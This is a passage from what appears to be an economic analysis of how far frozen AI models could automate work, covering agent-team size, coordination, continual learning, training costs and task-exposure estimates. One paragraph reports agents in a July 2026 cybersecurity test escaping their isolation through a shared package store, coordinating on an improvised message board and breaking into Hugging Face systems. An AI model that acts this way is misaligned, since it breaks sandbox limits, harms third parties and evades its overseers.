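The difference between finance and PlanCraft comes from the structure of the work. To analyse a merger, one agent can read the regulatory news, another can read the company's filings and a third can look at operations. The orchestrator then combines what they find. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone and then crafts the wall. A team of three agents split this job. One researched the recipe, one checked the inventory and one did the crafting, although only the last was necessary. The agents' messages to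 each other used up rounds they needed for thinking.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. As models improve, single agents will pass that level on more tasks, so teams will be useful mainly for harder ones.

Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed, so these results don't directly show what happens when copies are plentiful. A company with spare chips can give every member of a team as much time as a single agent would have had. The company would pay for this, though, since teams in their comparison needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent for the same performance. The SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench results are rough, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

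Later experiments mostly agree that teams of agents help only under certain conditions. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that one agent matched or beat five team designs across three model families when the agent and the teams had equal budgets of thinking tokens. The exception was when the single agent could no longer make good use of the text in its context. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that accuracy rises and then falls as more agents running on the same model join a debate. In abstract algebra, it peaked at 75 percent with four or five agents and dropped to 50 percent with six. Scores such as 94.12 percent, which is 16 out of 17, suggest that the tests had few questions, so the exact peak is unreliable.

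In software development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents. With more agents, each one used more tokens, and total use kept rising. These results measure token use, not software quality, so a larger team could still be worthwhile for someone in a hurry.

### Competence and coordination

The same problem limits the size of human firms, and economists have studied it since Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind apply the question to AI in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026). They argue that transformation depends on how well agents work together as well as on their skill at single tasks, and they set out the mathematics in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026).

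Competence, in their model, is skill at particular tasks, and it raises the output of a firm of any size. Coordination determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. In their worked example, a firm with *m* workers, competence L and average coordination *y* produces, per worker,

L × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last factor is the cost of keeping everyone informed, which keeps growing as long as *y* is below 1. Output per worker is highest at

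*m* = 1.75 ÷ (1 − *y*) − 1

For AI that coordinates as well as the average person in the example, *y* is 0.78 and the best firm size is seven copies. Making each copy ten times as competent multiplies the firm's output by ten, but the best size is still seven. Raising *y* to 0.9 increases the best size to 16 or 17, and raising it to 0.97 increases it to 57. If *y* is above 1, there is no best size, because every additional copy makes the others more productive.

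Imas and colleagues use these quantities to define thresholds. Minimal AGI matches the average person working alone, in both competence and coordination. Supercompetent AI beats every human at every task in the model, but its coordination is no higher than 1. Supercooperative AI has coordination above 1, and artificial superintelligence is both supercompetent and supercooperative. A single giant AI firm takes over a large market only when coordination passes 1.

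The model also explains why a group of people can outperform a group of copies that are individually better. In its example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Because a product needs both skills, each has a competence of 1.8 alone, but together they have 5. Two copies of one model have the same strengths and weaknesses, so pairing them doesn't raise their competence. There is some evidence that people benefit from complementary skills. According to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese press report on the essay, the DeepMind team tested 100 people in six subjects, and pairs with complementary skills did 32 percent better than random pairs.

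The figure of seven copies depends on a value, 1.75, that Imas and colleagues chose for illustration rather than measured, and on a formula they call somewhat ad hoc. Its closeness to the eight agents in the software experiment is therefore a coincidence. 新智元 reports measurements in which the output of AI teams grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. At that rate, 100 copies working together produce 9 to 23 times as much as one.

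Large numbers of copies can still be useful when the best team size is small. Someone with 70 million copies can run ten million teams of seven, and if there are enough separate jobs, output grows in proportion to the number of teams. But putting all 70 million on one project would not produce anything like 70 million times the progress. Large numbers of today's models would therefore help most with work that consists of many separate jobs, and much less with a single large project.

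How badly present models coordinate is less certain. Imas and colleagues cite benchmarks on which teams failed 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and experiments in which adding agents gave roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. They also quote Kim and colleagues' finding that teams without communication amplified errors 17.2-fold. That figure estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, but the share of tasks that failed rose only 1.1- to 1.3-fold.

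One of their examples arguably points the other way, because it involved coordination among far more than seven agents. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated discovered a shared store of software packages. They improvised a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown because the agents shared false beliefs about how they were being graded and did not do their assigned work.

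Firms that use AI have a similar problem. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports that in almost every company he hears from, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, but the company as a whole has not. He blames this largely on AI being a "single-player technology", built for one person working with one AI or directing many agents. A company that gives 10,000 employees a powerful AI therefore has 10,000 private accounts and no organisational advantage.

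If training runs stop growing, it matters a great deal whether better coordination requires larger ones. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that general AI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system called *Economy of Minds*, in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act and earn or lose it according to what they contribute. Its developers think better rules can make groups of models more capable without stronger individual models. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* sorts the failures recorded in 1,642 runs of agent teams and finds that nearly all match problems that human organisations also have to solve, so some of what managers know may apply to agent teams.

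Developers could use rules of this kind even if the weights never changed again. They could also train models to cooperate without a larger pretraining run, but this has proved difficult. Imas and colleagues cite an interview with Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who attributes less than 10 percent of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents. When developers train agents together, the agents easily settle into working independently instead of dividing the work.

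## Decide what a fixed model can still be taught

All copies of a model share its gaps, so the value of running more of them depends partly on whether anyone can fill those gaps once larger training runs stop. A developer can change the weights, or a firm can leave them alone and change what the model works with, such as its tools, its documents and the notes it keeps between sessions. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on series of professional assignments, puts both in one formula:

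(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is everything the harness stores outside them, and e is new experience, such as a failed command or a manager's comment. U is whatever procedure turns the experience into a lasting change. If the weights are frozen, as in version (a) of the stall, only s can change.

Version (a) still allows better tools, document retrieval and written memory. Version (b) adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including new methods for both. Version (c) allows training on data from every job, but not new training methods.

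### Tools and surrounding software

A better harness can raise a model's score as much as a new model would. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out how unfamiliar environments behave. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness, which carried forward only the notes the model saved. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and summarised long conversations, it scored 99.9 percent, and the cost fell from $26,000 to $19,000.

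The harness matters for office work too. *Continual Learning Exam* ran the same six models in two harnesses. On average, they completed 28 percent of the assignments in Hermes-Agent and 17 percent in OpenClaw. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 27 percent in one and 10 percent in the other.

Gains like these are available in every version of the stall, but they run out. When a firm switches from a poor harness to a good one, it uncovers ability the model already had, so there is less left to uncover.

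### Further training

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable at things it sometimes gets right, but people disagree about whether it can do more. In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a May 2025 interview with two Anthropic researchers, Patel raised a Tsinghua University study in which the original model, given enough attempts, could answer as many questions as its reinforcement-trained version. This suggested that the training had only made good answers more frequent. Sholto Douglas replied that the study used Llama and Qwen models and probably little computing power for the reinforcement learning. He pointed out that DeepMind's Go and chess programs had learned from reward alone to play better than any person.

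Douglas also said that a model has to succeed sometimes, or it gets no reward to learn from. If a fixed model's success rate on a task is zero, reinforcement learning on the whole task fails for the same reason that extra copies fail. People can get around this by demonstrating the task or rewarding partial steps, but they have to be paid for this work.

It is uncertain how much general ability another round of post-training would add. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 was cheap, partly because developers had previously spent so little on reinforcement learning. In the interview, Patel recalled a figure of about $1 million, at a time when the underlying models cost hundreds of millions. Later steps may cost far more. Patel cites Toby Ord's 2025 estimate, based on OpenAI's charts, that a gain comparable to a whole GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. If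 that is even roughly right, version (b) could add many new skills but not another generation's worth of general improvement.

### Could enough data automate office work?

Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken thought new skills would be enough. Bricken told Patel that even if AI progress totally stalled, white-collar work should be automated within five years, because the data on each job is valuable and fairly easy to collect. He said this would hold even if people had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed it would be worth the money, since the cost is trivial compared with the salaries.

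Douglas was assuming that algorithms had stalled, as in version (c), but that a model's weights could still be changed, which his plan requires. When Patel asked what data he had in mind, Douglas imagined training on recordings of every screen in America. A model that had seen how people carry out long projects could then practise on goals that are easy to judge, such as building a website that works and that people like, without someone grading every small step. He spoke of using the recordings for pretraining, which might need a large run of its own.

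Patel replied in his June 2025 essay that less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear. He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast to make automatic transcripts read well, pick clips to post, and help draft essays. He rated the results five out of ten, which impressed him, but he had no way to raise them to eight. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few suggestions were bad. After he rewrote the paragraph himself and showed the model his version, its next suggestions were good, but the improvement lasted only until the session ended. Claude 4 Opus could technically rewrite his transcripts, but he still hired a person to do it.

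He did not think improving the written instructions would help much. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one notes on what went wrong, a method by which nobody would learn to play. Even in programming, where text captures most of what matters, Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary of their session left out the reason for the change.

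In December 2025 Patel restated the argument with more emphasis on cost. At a dinner, a biologist had told him that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel objected that this would not be worth the cost, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and would need a separate training pipeline for each small task. He accepted that developers should train common skills, such as using a browser, once for everyone. But he thought most jobs require a hundred small judgements a day that depend on the firm, the person and the day.

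### The replies to Patel

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied below the original essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at this because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but he considers these differences of degree. He guessed that simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, and that it only looked impossible because no company offered it as an easy feature.

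Greenblatt still doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. He thought that being bad agents or getting confused held models back more on most useful tasks than a failure to learn did. Models have become better agents and less confused since 2025, so the failure to learn on the job probably accounts for a larger share of their remaining limitations than it did then.

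Mowshowitz disagreed with Patel more completely. He argued in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that if a few corrected paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a collection of them and add it to the context at the start of every session. He could also stop Claude Code from undoing an improvement by explaining in a code comment why it is there. The saxophone comparison also leaves out that a model's user can give the student hundreds of thousands of words of instruction, build tools for the difficult parts, and rewind the same student to the same moment as often as necessary.

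His economic argument is most relevant if AI progress stalls. Firms put great effort into training people, and many employees take years to produce more than they cost. Few firms put comparable effort into an AI system, which makes sense while models improve so quickly. If progress stopped, that investment would become more attractive, and firms could copy whatever worked. Patel's hundred hours are therefore weak evidence about what a large firm could achieve with a model it expected to keep for ten years.

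*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 essay, explains how an agent could learn without changing its weights. After each task, the agent writes short notes that stay in its context, such as a client's preferred language, and longer documentation that it can look up when needed. The essay attributes the poor results so far to models being bad at writing and using notes. To write useful notes, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not. Developers could train this skill directly by having one copy write notes, giving them to another copy, and rewarding the model based on how well the second copy does. Versions (b) and (c) would both allow that training, since it uses ordinary reinforcement learning.

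### Do agents learn from experience?

A model can remember what happened without getting better at the work. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many tests of AI memory supply a finished history and then ask questions about it, which measures recall. Measuring learning requires comparing the same system with and without its earlier experience.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, made this comparison in six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure names and inconsistent formats. An agent that learns how the database is organised needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The measure of learning is

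gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context, gained 25.4 percent. With that gain, a system that would score 40 out of 100 from a fresh start would reach about 55.

Elaborate memory software did not help. With GPT-5.4, keeping the history unedited gave a gain of 20.1 percent, while ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gave 8.6 percent and cost more than three times as much. Agents often kept early mistakes even after feedback showed that they were wrong. The gains varied greatly by task. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, achieved 65 percent of the possible improvement in sales forecasting, but the leading system learned almost nothing from a series of studies of disease outbreaks, where correlations seem to have misled it.

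Newer models learn more from practice. Epoch AI tests learning with *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game that takes an experienced player two to four hours. The agent plays repeatedly and can take notes. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little sign of learning over 30 playthroughs. By October, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives in one setting when it had ten playthroughs instead of two. Other frontier models gained two or three. Going from 10 playthroughs to 18 had little effect, so the agents seem to have done most of their learning early.

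In that test, models got better at learning from notes because developers released better models, and a stall would end that improvement. Under version (a), models would keep the learning ability they have in December 2026. They could still accumulate notes but would not get better at writing them.

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to ordinary employment. It covers 89 professional roles, with 120 series of five assignments, and lets agents keep notes and skills throughout while their weights stay fixed. When agents could revise failed work once after feedback, completion rates rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness. This gain doesn't isolate learning, because the agents got a second attempt along with the feedback and were never tested with their memories erased between series.

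The 2026 evidence contradicts Patel's claim that users are stuck with the abilities a model has out of the box. It better supports his broader point that models don't improve at work as people do. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen still considered people better at continual learning. No experiment described here followed an agent through six months in one job, the period Patel had in mind for a human video editor.

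A new method could change this without a larger training run. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that techniques for storing experience in the weights may be closer than most people assume. Developers could use them under version (b), but not under (a) or (c). Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He expected the effect to be enormous, because copies could combine what they had learned in every job. So a halt to large training runs might not keep AI at its present level for long if it allowed this research to continue.

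### How a frozen model ages

A model's knowledge ends at its training cutoff, usually some months before its release. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives May 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in early 2026. He expected it to have been trained on his older writing but not on his website's newer documentation, which he would have to supply himself. Each new model is trained on more recent text, which partly solves this problem as long as developers keep releasing models. By 2031, a model frozen in December 2026 would have no information about five years of laws, products and software except what someone supplied.

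Retrieval can supply the missing facts, but they take up space in the context. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of an agent with a million-token context that needs half of it for each task. If the agent does ten tasks a day and keeps 1,000 tokens of notes from each, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. According to the essay, a better model should have arrived by then to inherit the notes and compress them. In a stall, no such model arrives, so the agent has to be more selective. If it keeps 1,000 tokens a day instead of 10,000, the space lasts about 500 days. It can also move details into documents and look them up when needed.

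Outdated knowledge is harder to deal with than missing knowledge. A frozen model will keep using old software commands after they stop working, and the results from the database migration suggest that agents are slow to stop relying on information that has become false.

Under version (b), developers could train the model on recent material, though they would risk catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied this problem in models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch, where 25 product configurations came into use over five years while old ones stayed in production. Methods designed to learn new configurations without forgetting old ones reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning. These were not language models, so the figure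 does not apply to them, but it suggests that careful updating can be very valuable in a workplace that keeps changing.

### What it costs to teach one job

Whether Douglas or Patel is right about a particular job depends largely on how many people do it the same way. Suppose a clerical job pays $50,000 a year and extra training lets a model take over a fifth of the work, saving $10,000 per worker. If running the model and checking its output cost half of that, $5,000 is left. Most of the cost would be for checking. Claude Opus 5 completed 286 assignments in *Continual Learning Exam* for $721, or about $2.50 each including failed attempts, which the clerk earns in six minutes.

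An AI company might commission 10,000 practice assignments to teach a model the parts of the job that are the same at every firm. If each assignment takes an expert ten hours at $100 an hour, the data costs $10 million. Another $10 million for computing power and engineers brings the total to $20 million. Suppose that collecting data on one firm's own procedures and training the model on them costs $200,000. All these costs are assumptions, chosen to show how the result depends on scale.

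| What the model learns | Workers affected | Cost of data and training | Net saving per year | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills common to the whole occupation | 1,000,000 | $20 million | $5 billion | 1.5 days |
| Procedures of a large department | 100 | $200,000 | $500,000 | 5 months |
| Procedures of a small office | 5 | $200,000 | $25,000 | 8 years |
| Preferences of one employer with one editor | 1 | $200,000 | $5,000 | 40 years |

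The first row supports Douglas's view. Even if the training cost a hundred times as much, it would pay for itself in five months. Repeating the training for 500 office occupations at the original price would cost $10 billion. The last row describes Patel's situation, in which he was right to hire a person.

If AI progress stalled, custom training would become worthwhile for jobs with fewer workers. A firm that spends $200,000 on training needs at least 80 people in the job to recover the money if a better model makes the training obsolete after six months, but only eight if the model is fixed and the training stays useful for five years. This supports Mowshowitz's argument that firms would invest more in teaching their models once progress stopped.

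Cheaper training would make more tasks worth teaching. Greenblatt suggested that an AI could run the training loop for Patel's podcast tasks. If that cut the cost to $5,000, even an employer with one editor would recover it in a year. Small tasks like the macrophage example would still not justify training. A task that takes up 1 percent of one person's time at the same pay is worth $500 a year, or $250 after running and checking costs, so a $5,000 training run would take 20 years to pay off. For work that consists mostly of such tasks, a fixed model would have to rely on written notes.

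## Estimate which tasks language models could take on

Language models can't do some work, such as laying bricks, so the next quantity needed is E, the amount of work in the economy that is suitable for them. Economists estimate it by measuring exposure, the share of tasks that a model could in principle do or speed up substantially. They split each occupation into tasks, rate every task against a written rubric, and average the ratings, giving more weight to occupations that employ more people or pay more in wages. Most use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists about 19,000 tasks for roughly 1,000 occupations.

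### The 2023 ratings

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, made the estimate that most later work builds on. By their definition, a task is exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time it takes a worker without lowering the quality. Each task gets one of four labels:

- E0: no such saving is possible, for example because the work is physical or depends on meeting people.
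- E1: a chat window alone is enough, as in translating a text or summarising a document of medium length.
- E2: the model alone is not enough, but it is easy to imagine additional software that would be, such as a program that searches a firm's own records.
- E3: the saving requires a system that can also read and create images. The analysis combines these tasks with E2.

The researchers and people who had reviewed model output for OpenAI rated the tasks, and an early version of GPT-4 rated them separately. The human raters put 15 percent of tasks in E1 and 47 percent in E1 and E2 together. GPT-4 put 14 percent in E1 and 56 percent in the two together. A compromise measure, β, counts each E2 task as half a task, which gives 31 percent for the human ratings and 35 percent for GPT-4's.

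Most of the exposure therefore depended on software that people still had to build. With the model alone, 3 percent of US workers would have more than half of their tasks exposed, compared with up to 49 percent with the added software. Eloundou and colleagues expected the economic effect to keep growing even if development of new capabilities stopped immediately, which is in effect a forecast for version (a) of the stall.

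### From half the time saved to no person at all

When AI halves the time a task takes, a person still has to do the rest. The same researchers therefore used a second scale to rate how much of a task AI could complete at high quality: none (T0), less than half (T1), 50 to 90 percent (T2), 90 to 99 percent (T3) or all of it (T4). The table applies both scales to an invented purchasing officer's work. The exposure labels follow examples in the rubric, while the hours and the last column are assumptions.

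| Task | Share of the week | Exposure | Share of the task AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and edit letters to suppliers | 20% | E1 | 90–99% (T3) |
| Summarise suppliers' documents | 10% | E1 | 100% (T4) |
| Search the firm's records for past prices | 30% | E2 | 90–99% (T3) |
| Negotiate purchases | 20% | E2 | 50–90% (T2) |
| Inspect deliveries and repair faulty goods | 20% | E0 | 0% (T0) |

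On the first scale, 30 percent of the officer's week is directly exposed, and 80 percent is exposed with added software. If AI halves the time for all of that work, it frees 40 percent of the week, or two days. But a copy could take over only 10 percent, or half a day, without a person involved. Letters and record searches take up half the week, and both still need a person for the last few percent.

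The total on the second scale also depends on how one weights the categories. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a report for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon (2025) counts T2 tasks at 70 percent, T3 at 95, T4 at 100 and the rest at zero. With these weights, the purchasing officer would score 72 percent. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) counted T3 at 75 percent and left out T2, which would give the officer 48 percent. Arnon explains that Acemoglu took the dataset's score of 0.5 for T2 to mean that AI could do exactly half of the task.

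These choices explain why Arnon finds 40 percent of US labour income exposed and Acemoglu about 20 percent, although both used the same ratings. Counting T1 tasks at a quarter weight would raise Arnon's figure to 48 percent. He estimates that AI could do only about 1 percent of US jobs entirely, without significant oversight, but could do 90 to 99 percent of the work in jobs that make up more than a quarter of US employment.

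### New ratings in 2026

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven open-weight models rate the O*NET tasks again, this time for an AI agent that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. Each model received recent news and research related to the task, split the task into parts, and labeled it by the part that takes the most time. The models put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in E2 and E3, compared with GPT-4's 41 percent, but six of the seven labeled more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had.

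The total depends heavily on how much one counts tasks that need software nobody has built yet (E2 and E3). By the 2023 ratings, 5.5 million US workers are in occupations scoring above one half if these tasks count for nothing, and 74.1 million if they count in full. By the new ratings, the range is 13.9 to 48.7 million. Mouchel and colleagues regard how much to count them as a value judgement that data cannot settle. But in a stall there is a good case for counting them almost in full, because firms would have years to build the software.

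Some occupations' scores changed considerably in a version of the index that Mouchel and colleagues fitted to actual use of Anthropic's Claude. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, and court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21.

The average task score also fell, from 0.35 to 0.31 even before that fitting, which is surprising given how much models have improved since 2023. The raters were small models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and may have lowered the average by underestimating larger models. The instructions also affected the scores, since the average was 0.47 when the same seven models rated the tasks without the background material and the splitting procedure. The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI can do less than people thought in 2023.

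Another kind of index links progress in AI to the human abilities each occupation requires, and gives the occupation a relative score. Eloundou and colleagues found that one such index was mostly unrelated to their own ratings once they took other measures into account. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) puts a 2021 ability index and the GPT-4 ratings on a common scale, but warns that sharing a scale doesn't mean they cover the same technology. A relative score can help rank occupations, but it can't supply E because it doesn't give the share of the work that AI could do.

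International figures are even less precise. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI will affect almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide, according to MIT Sloan, but AI can affect a job without being able to do most of it. Estimates that apply US task lists to other countries also assume that people with the same job title do the same work everywhere.

### What people use AI for

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic introduced a measure called observed exposure in March 2026. A task counts if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude and the 2023 ratings classed it as feasible. Tasks that Claude does automatically get full weight, and tasks where it assists a person get half. By this measure, Claude covers 33 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, where theoretical exposure is 94 percent. Coverage is 75 percent for computer programmers. It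 is zero for 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards.

Theoretical exposure is higher partly because other obstacles can prevent people from using a model for a task it can do. The law may require a person to do the task, the firm may lack the necessary software, or someone may have to check every result. For example, raters in 2023 classed authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. Models also fail at some tasks that raters considered feasible, and Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer, according to Anthropic's January 2026 report on usage.

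Part of the gap comes from the measurement. Observed exposure misses work that people do with other companies' models, and lawyers often use specialised services. It also counts tasks that appear fewer than 100 times in the data as zero. In a survey that Anthropic (2026) launched in April, workers reported that AI could do more of their work than the observed exposure of their occupations suggests.

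The measure isn't an independent check on the 2023 ratings, because it leaves out every task they classed as infeasible. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* makes the same objection to using hybrid scores as evidence of adoption. The raw usage data are more informative. Anthropic found that 97 percent of observed tasks were in categories the ratings classed as feasible, so the ratings separate broadly suitable from unsuitable work.

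The ratings are much worse at finer distinctions. If we pick two feasible tasks at random, one that people use Claude for and one that they don't, the 2023 rating is higher for the first task only 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50 percent. For the new ratings by Mouchel and colleagues, the figure is 64 to 67 percent.

### What the ratings miss

A list of tasks leaves out much of the coordination and responsibility in a job. In the 2023 rubric, prescribing allergy medication and negotiating a contract are both E2, although a doctor still has to make the final decision on the prescription and both sides of the negotiation would have to agree to use the tool. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may omit skills that a job tacitly requires, and that some tasks depend on others. They write that their analysis would be largely invalid if most work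 does not really divide into tasks.

Raters also disagree more than the headline figures suggest. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether exposure was direct (E1) for 81 percent of tasks, but they would have agreed on about 75 percent by chance, because each put only about 15 percent of tasks in E1. These rates imply that GPT-4 chose E1 for about a third of the tasks that people put there.

Part of the problem was that the human raters mostly judged general activities without knowing the occupation. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to a casino cashier, who handles cash in person, and to an online merchant. The two sets of ratings agree more closely on an occupation's average exposure than on single tasks, so the averages are more reliable.

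Ratings also become outdated. Under the 2023 rubric, raters assumed a model that could take in 2,000 words and had no information about the past year. The rubric classed summarising longer documents and looking up recent facts online as E2, and both are now standard features. Task-based studies set, at most, an upper bound for the models and software that the raters had in mind, though *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) treats them as an upper bound on what AI could automate. The ratings would become outdated more slowly during a stall, because only the tools and any further post-training could change which ratings are correct.

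### From exposed to profitable tasks

Exposure ratings take no account of whether automation would save money. Acemoglu allowed for this by multiplying the exposed share of the economy, about 20 percent, by the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years, which he put at 23 percent:

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

That is a little under 5 percent of the economy. Applying the same 23 percent to Arnon's exposure estimate of 40 percent gives just over 9 percent.

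The 23 percent comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), which studied computer vision rather than language models. It assumes each firm would pay $1.765 million to develop its own system and $243,000 a year to maintain it. In the paper's example, five bakers spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients, which costs the bakery $14,000 a year. The bakery would save about $65,000 over the system's five-year life, at the study's discount rate of 5 percent. Development and maintenance alone would cost $2.9 million, so the bakery would need about 220 bakers to break even.

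Svanberg and colleagues found that changing any one of their cost assumptions raised the profitable share to 33 percent at most. Even with free data, free computing power and only a small engineering team, the share reached 49 percent, because much of the work is spread across small firms.

The assumption that every firm builds its own system is now out of date for many tasks. A bakery can send photographs to a rented general model, whose developer spreads the cost of training over all its customers. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi et al., 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, finds that when each firm builds its own system, it is worth automating work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for vision tasks. The figure is much higher when all firms use one system. The study also finds that it is often cheapest to automate only part of a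 task, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last.

Acemoglu's 20 percent is also out of date, because it rests on the 2023 ratings and excludes tasks that AI could do 50 to 90 percent of. But computing now costs more than Svanberg and colleagues assumed. They allowed at most about $0.40 for each hour of human work, whereas the GPT-5 tokens for an hour's worth of software work cost $1 to $10 in October 2025. Small firms also still have to connect a model to their records and have someone check what it does.

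Neither study gives a profitable share for language models. If the 49 percent from the cheapest vision scenario also applied to them, Arnon's exposure figure would imply that about 20 percent of the US economy is worth automating. In a workforce of 131 million, that is the work of 26 million people on average pay, compared with 6 million by Acemoglu's calculation and 52 million if every exposed task were profitable. The chips available worldwide at the end of 2026 could run 5 million to 230 million worker-equivalents of a frontier model, which ranges from too few for the profitable work in the United States alone to several times what that work requires.

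## Check how often models finish real work

Exposure raters judge what a model could do, but they don't give it the actual work. Copies add to output only when they succeed, so we next need the success rate, *p*. Measuring it means giving a model a complete job, letting it finish, and comparing the result with what a competent professional would have handed in.

The best-known tests give very different results. In one, models matched human experts by early 2026. In another, the best agent completed about one project in six as of July. A third measures the length of software tasks that agents can finish, and the strongest models have reached the limit of what it can measure.

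### Deliverables that experts compare

For OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. Others in the same occupation compare the model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), building the test took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts, and Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better. Stronger models have since replaced both.

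A model can reach parity with experts and still be unable to hold an expert's job. A model that wins half of its comparisons and makes a serious mistake in the other half is at parity, but an employer would still have to read everything it wrote. The tasks are also tidier than most work. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect scores to rise with real usefulness, but think even high scores would not imply end-to-end automation, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

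### Projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance commissions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of at least 25 hours and about $600 per project. An agent gets the client's brief and files and works alone. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

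In late 2025, the best agent completed six projects, or 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 6.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent, and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent, or 38 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave an earlier score of 16.1 percent for Fable 5, which would have been 14.6 percent if all the projects then missing had counted as failures. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the current rate is probably higher.

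Better harnesses may explain part of the rise. The newer agents could operate a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. Firms could keep improving harnesses in these ways without changing the model.

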